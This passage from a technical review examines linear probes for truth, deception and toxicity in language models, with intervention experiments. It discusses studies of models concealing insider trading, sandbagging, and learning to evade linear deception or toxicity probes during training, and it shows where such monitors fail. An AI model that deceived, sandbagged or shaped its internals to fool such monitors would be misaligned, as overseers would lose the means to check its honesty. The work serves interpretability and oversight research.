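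The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the assistant's own answers, where the role matters more. But Sturgeon's group got similar results with statements in the assistant's turn. The length and gradual pace of the conversations in Lampinen's study may matter more, since Sturgeon's group set up each character with a prompt, a few examples or training.

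### Eight earlier probes and a conspiracy theorist

For an ordinary assistant, the true answer is also the likely one and the one that the context calls for. A role can separate them:

| Reply | True | Likely from the model | Fits the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default assistant writes that the Moon landing was real | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A conspiracy-theorist persona writes that it was staged | No | Yes | Yes |
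| The experimenter inserts the first reply after the persona's prompt | Yes | No | No |

von Klinski and colleagues used this design to test eight earlier linear probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat. They collected 8,916 replies from three models to 1,486 questions, with each model answering once as itself and once as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard. In the first test, each reply follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both replies follow the persona's prompt.

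Three further tests each set truth against one other property. In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the model is almost certain to give one. In the belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so. In the compliance test, the prompt requires square brackets, and the choice is between a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]" for 7 + 6. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

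| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
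| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe: chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

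Most earlier probes score well in the first column, but several drop sharply once both replies follow the same prompt. Inserting a reply that the model would not have written does not alone cause this drop, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 when both replies followed the default assistant's prompt instead.

The compliance column suggests a better explanation, which is that a probe can learn to detect rule-breaking. In the training data of many probes, a dishonest reply also breaks the model's usual rules. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the incorrect but properly formatted answer above the correct one, and the exception was reversed on two of the other four tests. The probe trained on paired replies to the same prompt stayed at 0.90 with the persona, perhaps because the prompt could not help it tell the replies apart during training.

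The plain truth probe failed on the persona replies mostly because it read the last token of the statement. When it read the marker that ends the assistant's turn instead, its score on those replies rose from 0.63 to 0.90 without any new training examples.

To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, and labelled the factually correct answer as honest. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the training examples opposed truth to likelihood and compliance in much the same way. The persona scores are better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. On two Gemma models the new probe never averaged below 0.90, although it scored only 0.69 for the wizard persona in Gemma 3.

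Compliance, likelihood and belief cannot be the only confounders, because the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 scored at least 0.99 on the tests for all three but only 0.17 when both replies followed the persona's prompt.

### Pirates, poets and the instruction to deceive

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines probes trained to separate replies given under honest and deceptive instructions, in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On ordinary text, their AUROC was at least 0.998. The study then changed the style of the text in eight ways, including pirate talk, slang and poetry, and the average AUROC fell to 0.76 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the largest. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.98 in both models, so a usable signal remained after the style changed.

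That signal is probably the instruction and not the falsehood. According to a summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the model answered correctly in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected only whether the answer was false could not tell those cases from honest ones. Counting them as ties, its AUROC could be at most

1 − 0.29/2 = 0.86

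or 0.80 if the share is 41%. The actual probes scored almost 1, so they must have used something else that differs between the two conditions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) likewise found that deceptive instructions shift the hidden states substantially, while truthful and neutral ones leave them similar.

The Gemma study also tested whether the probes merely track the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, since lying might make a model less certain. The correlation between entropy and the probes' scores was at most 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the signal that entropy predicts lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. This is good evidence that the probes don't need entropy, but weaker evidence about whether they use it, because a probe with several redundant cues can lose one and still have an AUROC of almost 1. The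 test also provides little evidence about semantic entropy.

The study's probes failed to transfer between kinds of deception. This is better evidence against a single deception direction than one reason the study gives, which is that the hidden states' main axis of variation gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. That low figure shows only that the largest differences between hidden states are mostly about something other than the instruction. Other single directions did much better, since every linear probe scores text along one direction and some probes reached 0.998.

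### Deceptive text without a deceiver

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect something closer to intent. They trained probes on contrasting instructions and simple role-play, then tested them in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. The AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B was 0.96–0.999. However, Apollo Research, where the work was done, notes that the instruction probe gave much lower scores to ordinary replies on unrelated subjects, so it may partly detect text about deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.374 for a probe with the same default prompts on another benchmark, which tests for statements that contradict facts the model knows.

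A small replication ran the 70-billion-parameter model's replies through five other models with 1 to 9 billion. It trained probes on role-play, insider trading or sandbagging and tested each probe on all three. The average AUROC was 0.88–0.91 within a dataset but 0.468 across datasets. Probes trained on role-play consistently ranked sandbagging replies in the wrong order, with AUROCs of 0.16–0.27. Without those five results, the average across datasets is 0.52, close to chance.

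Even the 1-billion model's probe separated sandbagging from honest answers almost perfectly within that dataset. It could hardly have detected an intention to underperform, because the model had only read the answers, which another model had written. The probe could have used a much simpler cue, the benchmark each question came from, which alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.946.

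## Interventions: does the model use what the probe reads?

An intervention changes a model's hidden state partway through a run to test whether the model uses the direction that a probe has found. Unlike a stress test, it leaves the input text unchanged.

### Steering, erasure and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction d to the hidden state h. Erasure removes the part of h that lies along d. Patching replaces h with the hidden state from a run on a different text.

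steering: h′ = h + αd

erasure: h′ = h − (u·h)u

patching: h′ = h from the other run

Patching inserts a state that the model itself produced, so later layers receive fairly normal input. But it copies everything that differs between the two texts, so it can show which token and layer hold the relevant information, but not which direction. Erasure tests a single direction, but a null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the same information often lies along several directions. For example, removing one of Ying and colleagues' five general truth directions would leave the other four in place.

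Steering also tests a single direction, and the experimenter can increase α until the output changes, so positive results are easy to get but harder to interpret. Random directions overlap slightly, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions a push of length 64 along one typically moves the hidden state by about one unit along any other, including those that determine the answer. A large push can also produce hidden states unlike any the later layers processed in training. A convincing experiment therefore needs controls, such as smaller pushes, pushes in the opposite direction, pushes of the same length in unrelated directions, and a check on outputs that should not change.

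### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where to intervene. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. Copying at any of three places made the answer "TRUE" more likely: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The hidden states at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the model's answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

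They then steered those hidden states while the model judged Spanish translations. The directions came from probes trained on other topics. They added the direction to false statements, subtracted it from true ones, and measured a normalised indirect effect. For false statements it is

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Suppose that D is −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones. If steering raises D to 0.35 for the false statements, the effect is 0.85. At 1, the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones.

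| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than", difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than", difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
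| Probable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities changed the model's judgements about Spanish words, so the model seems to use something that the two topics share. However, the difference-of-means direction for probable text, which contains no facts, also had a large effect. A fairer estimate of the effect of truth is the excess over that control, which is 0.15 and 0.43 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.13 and 0.68 in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the control works because true translations are also probable. Steering on negated translations, where true statements tend to be improbable, would separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

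The advantage of difference-of-means directions may come partly from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark chose each push so that, by the probe's own score, the average false statement became the average true one. For a difference-of-means probe, this is the whole difference Δ between the class means. For any other probe, it is only the part of Δ along that probe's direction:

length of push = |Δ| × cosine between the direction and Δ

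If a logistic direction has a cosine of 0.2 with Δ, its push is a fifth as long as a push along Δ. Comparing pushes of equal length would show how much the direction itself matters.

A probe that classifies more accurately does not always steer the model more strongly. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons classified the translations more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but in the 13-billion-parameter model their difference-of-means direction steered much less than the one from "larger than" alone.

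*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues, had earlier used steering to make a model's answers to benchmark questions more truthful. The method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads and leaves the others alone, to disturb the model less. The shift for each head is

α × σ × θ

where θ is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. A given α is therefore an equally unusual shift for every head. Marks and Tegmark note that this earlier work did not test its interventions out-of-distribution, as theirs did. An improvement on one benchmark could come from a direction that is specific to its questions.

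### Correct answers against random tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built two of the missing controls into their test. They take the opening of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and push the hidden state of its last token towards "true" and then away from it. Each time, they record the change in the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random sequence of tokens of the same length. These changes are invented:

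| Ending | Push towards true | Push away from true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Random | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The effect specific to the correct ending is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Subtracting the second row removes any shift that the push also causes in unrelated tokens. The final measure is the absolute value of this difference divided by the residual standard deviation, pooled over 48 combinations of model and dataset.

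At the stronger of the two intervention strengths, three standard deviations of the probe's scores, the effect was 0.439 for the "true" direction of the study's own probe, sAwMIL. It was 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' truth-and-polarity probe and 0.155 for the difference of means, with an ordinary SVM in between. Effects were larger at the stronger setting, as expected if the directions matter. These numbers are fractions of a standard deviation and are not comparable with the effects in the previous table, although both studies call their measure NIE.

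The control is still lenient, because random tokens are rarely a plausible way to finish the sentence. A push that made every country more likely would raise "Latvia" relative to random tokens and so would count as specific to truth. Another country, such as "Estonia", would be a stricter control. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a push towards "true" that made the correct ending *less* likely would count as a success. It also means that random error alone keeps the average above zero.

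The difference of means was the best method in Marks and Tegmark's experiment and the worst in this one. The two experiments use different rules to set the strength of the intervention. Their tasks also differ, since the model in Marks and Tegmark's experiment judges a finished statement, while the model in this one has yet to name the country. How well a type of probe steers a model evidently depends on such details.

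The truth-and-polarity probe was almost as good as sAwMIL at steering but much worse at classifying statements from other datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that its direction is causally relevant but noisy. To see how this can happen, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the probe's direction is (1, 1), and later layers use only the first number. Adding the direction raises that number by one in any dataset, so steering always works. But the probe's score also includes the second number. If that number is always 0, true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0) are easy to separate. If it is 3 or −3 in another dataset, for reasons unrelated to truth, the true statements score 4 and −2, the false ones score 2 and −4, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

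The scoring also explains part of the mismatch. Two-class probes lose points on the classification test for mislabelling statements about invented cities, while the steering test can only use statements that have a correct ending.

### When the general direction makes answers worse

Ying and colleagues found the opposite case, a direction that classifies well everywhere but doesn't help with steering. They steered Llama-8B at layer 15 while it considered 1,024 factual questions, and compared each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name:

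diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the direction trained on all domains lowered it by 0.07, so the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. These changes were small, and largest where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one (+0.10 and −0.11). Where the wrong answer was more probable, steering had almost no effect. The helpful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer but did not raise that of the correct one.

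Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, some of which are irrelevant or harmful for factual questions. To use invented figures, if steering along a factual direction adds 0.05 and steering along a sycophancy direction subtracts 0.12, steering along both subtracts 0.07. Their sycophancy direction hurt more than the general one, which fits this account. But they tested steering only on factual questions, so the general direction might still influence the model in other situations, such as when a user pressures it to agree.

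In their erasure experiments, retraining the probes shows what information is left but not whether the model's answers depend on it.

### Subtracting a toxicity direction

Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 medium continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, while subtracting a multiple of their toxicity probe's direction from the last layer's hidden states. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting one of the MLP vectors that promote toxic words instead lowered it to 0.305, and changed the model's most likely continuation of "Holy" from an obscenity to "Cow". Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24, so the subtraction did not badly damage the model's language.

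The effect is real, but it follows almost directly from where they intervened. After the last layer, the model scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by that word's output vector e. Leaving out the final rescaling, subtracting αw therefore changes the word's score by

−α(e·w)

Since this probe's direction lies close to obscenities, the subtraction makes them less likely whether or not earlier layers use any representation of toxicity.

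Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, object that directions found by probes may predict toxicity without causing it. They instead calculate how the probability of each toxic word changes with the last hidden state, and remove the main directions in which it does. This reduced toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B. But at the last layer, the gradient of a word's log probability is

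e_word − the average output vector, weighted by the words' probabilities

so their method, too, mostly removes directions that favour particular words. It is a useful way to detoxify a model, but it leaves the same question about earlier layers open.

### What preference training leaves in place

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with DPO, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. They used 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, and toxicity fell to 0.208. But the vectors that promote toxic words hardly changed, and every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

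To explain this, they write the output of an MLP as a sum of vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Here vᵢ is what neuron i adds to the residual stream, σ is a non-linear function, and kᵢ determines which hidden states x activate the neuron. After training, the toxic vectors vᵢ were still present, but their activations mᵢ were lower because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved x away from the region where these neurons activate. To test this explanation, Lee's group multiplied the kᵢ of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458 with no increase in perplexity, so preference training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

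Yang and colleagues attribute only a small part of the effect to these toxic neurons. They repeated the analysis in four models to find what accounts for the rest. They patched groups of neurons in the original model by setting their activations to the averages from the trained one. The table shows toxicity scores from the Detoxify classifier.

| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
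|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Preference training | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching four larger groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The four groups contain all the neurons whose output moved away from the toxicity direction during training. Some of them added less of a toxic vector, and others added more of a vector pointing the opposite way. Together the groups make up 52–58% of all neurons. The rest moved towards toxicity and partly cancelled the effect, so patching only the neurons that moved away from it was likely to reduce toxicity at least as much as training did. Still, the experiment supports the view that moving away from toxicity along the probe's direction, across very many neurons,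 makes the output less toxic.

Subtracting the probe's direction raised perplexity more in some of these models than in GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.72, so perplexity more than doubled, from 7 to 15. Preference training raised it by almost as much. Subtracting more of the direction lowered toxicity further but also raised perplexity further, so some of the drop in toxicity from large subtractions may come from general damage to the text.

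### Skipping the layers that encode toxic input

Waldis and colleagues found that less toxic models encode the toxicity of the prompt more strongly, which suggests that recognising toxic input helps a model avoid toxic output. To test whether the relation is causal, they skipped one layer at a time in the base OLMo model, from layer 2 to layer 10, where probes read toxicity best. The score for the most toxic of 25 continuations rose by 2.0 on average, apparently in percentage points, and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7. The increase reached 16.0 for profanity but was minor for threats.

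Skipping a layer is much less specific than erasing a direction, because it removes everything the layer computes, including grammar and the topic of the text. A damaged model might write more toxic text for many reasons. Information about toxicity from earlier layers also stays in the residual stream. A more direct test would erase only the probe's direction at layer 7, compare the result with erasing a random direction, and check whether perplexity stays the same.

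Waldis and colleagues' own results for models detoxified with DPO also complicate their account, since a model can evidently become less toxic without encoding toxicity more strongly. These models wrote less toxic text, but probes recovered less information from their hidden states, particularly in the upper layers. The loss extended to unrelated properties such as prompt length.

Their causal claim that removing information about toxicity makes the output more toxic seems to conflict with the steering results, where subtracting a toxicity direction makes it less toxic. Both could be true if the early layers represent whether the prompt is toxic and the last layer represents which words to write next. Erasing the information in the early layers could prevent the model from changing the subject, while subtracting the direction in the last layer makes swear words less likely.

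### Training against the probe

A developer could also use a toxicity probe as a training signal, rewarding the model for hidden states that the probe scores as harmless. But the model might then learn to produce toxic text that the probe misses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-1B without instruction tuning. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe on layer 20 picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, an ordinary text classifier picked the replies in a separate run.

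They then measured detection with probes that were not used to train the model, some fitted before that training (held-out) and others after it (retrained).

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. All three methods reduced toxicity, and detection remained better after training against probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to keep representing toxicity to distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

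A simpler reason the model did not learn to evade the probe is that the probe only chooses between texts, and DPO then trains on the texts alone. Changing the hidden states without changing the words would therefore bring no reward. The differences between the three methods are also uncertain, because each method was trained only once. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, only 11 to 15 replies were toxic, and the standard error of the 0.866 AUROC is about 0.07.

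A second experiment gave the model a direct incentive to evade the probe. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned it on toxic comments and added the probe's output to the training loss:

loss = error in predicting the text + λ × probe's probability of toxicity

When fine-tuning includes a penalty based on probes, training can lower the loss by changing the hidden states that the probes read. Toxicity rose to 35% with the penalty and 38% without it. The probes used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942–0.958, slightly below the 0.974 that such probes reached after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the hidden states changed in ways these probes partly missed. Retrained probes still reached 0.957–0.973, so toxicity remained readable along a somewhat different direction.

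This pressure was mild, with one pass over 10,000 comments. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner found models can learn to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes based on attention or on the highest token score are harder to evade. Retraining a probe also requires new labels. A text classifier can supply them for toxicity, but there may be no reliable source for lying, where a probe would be most valuable.

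### Semantic entropy

The main evidence for semantic entropy probes shows that they can read semantic entropy from hidden states. Kossen and colleagues tested the effect of helpful passages by changing the prompt, not by editing the hidden state, and Phillips and colleagues compared these probes with accuracy probes without steering the model. Neither study shows whether the direction a probe reads helps determine how much a model's answers vary.

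A comparable test would push the hidden state along the probe's direction at the end of the question, sample ten answers, and sort them by meaning. The test would need a control that pushes equally far in a random direction, because a large enough push in any direction could make the answers more erratic. The result would support the claim that the model uses the probe's direction if ten answers of "Paris" became five of "Paris" and five of "Rome", but not if only the wording varied, as in a mixture of "Paris" and "It's Paris".
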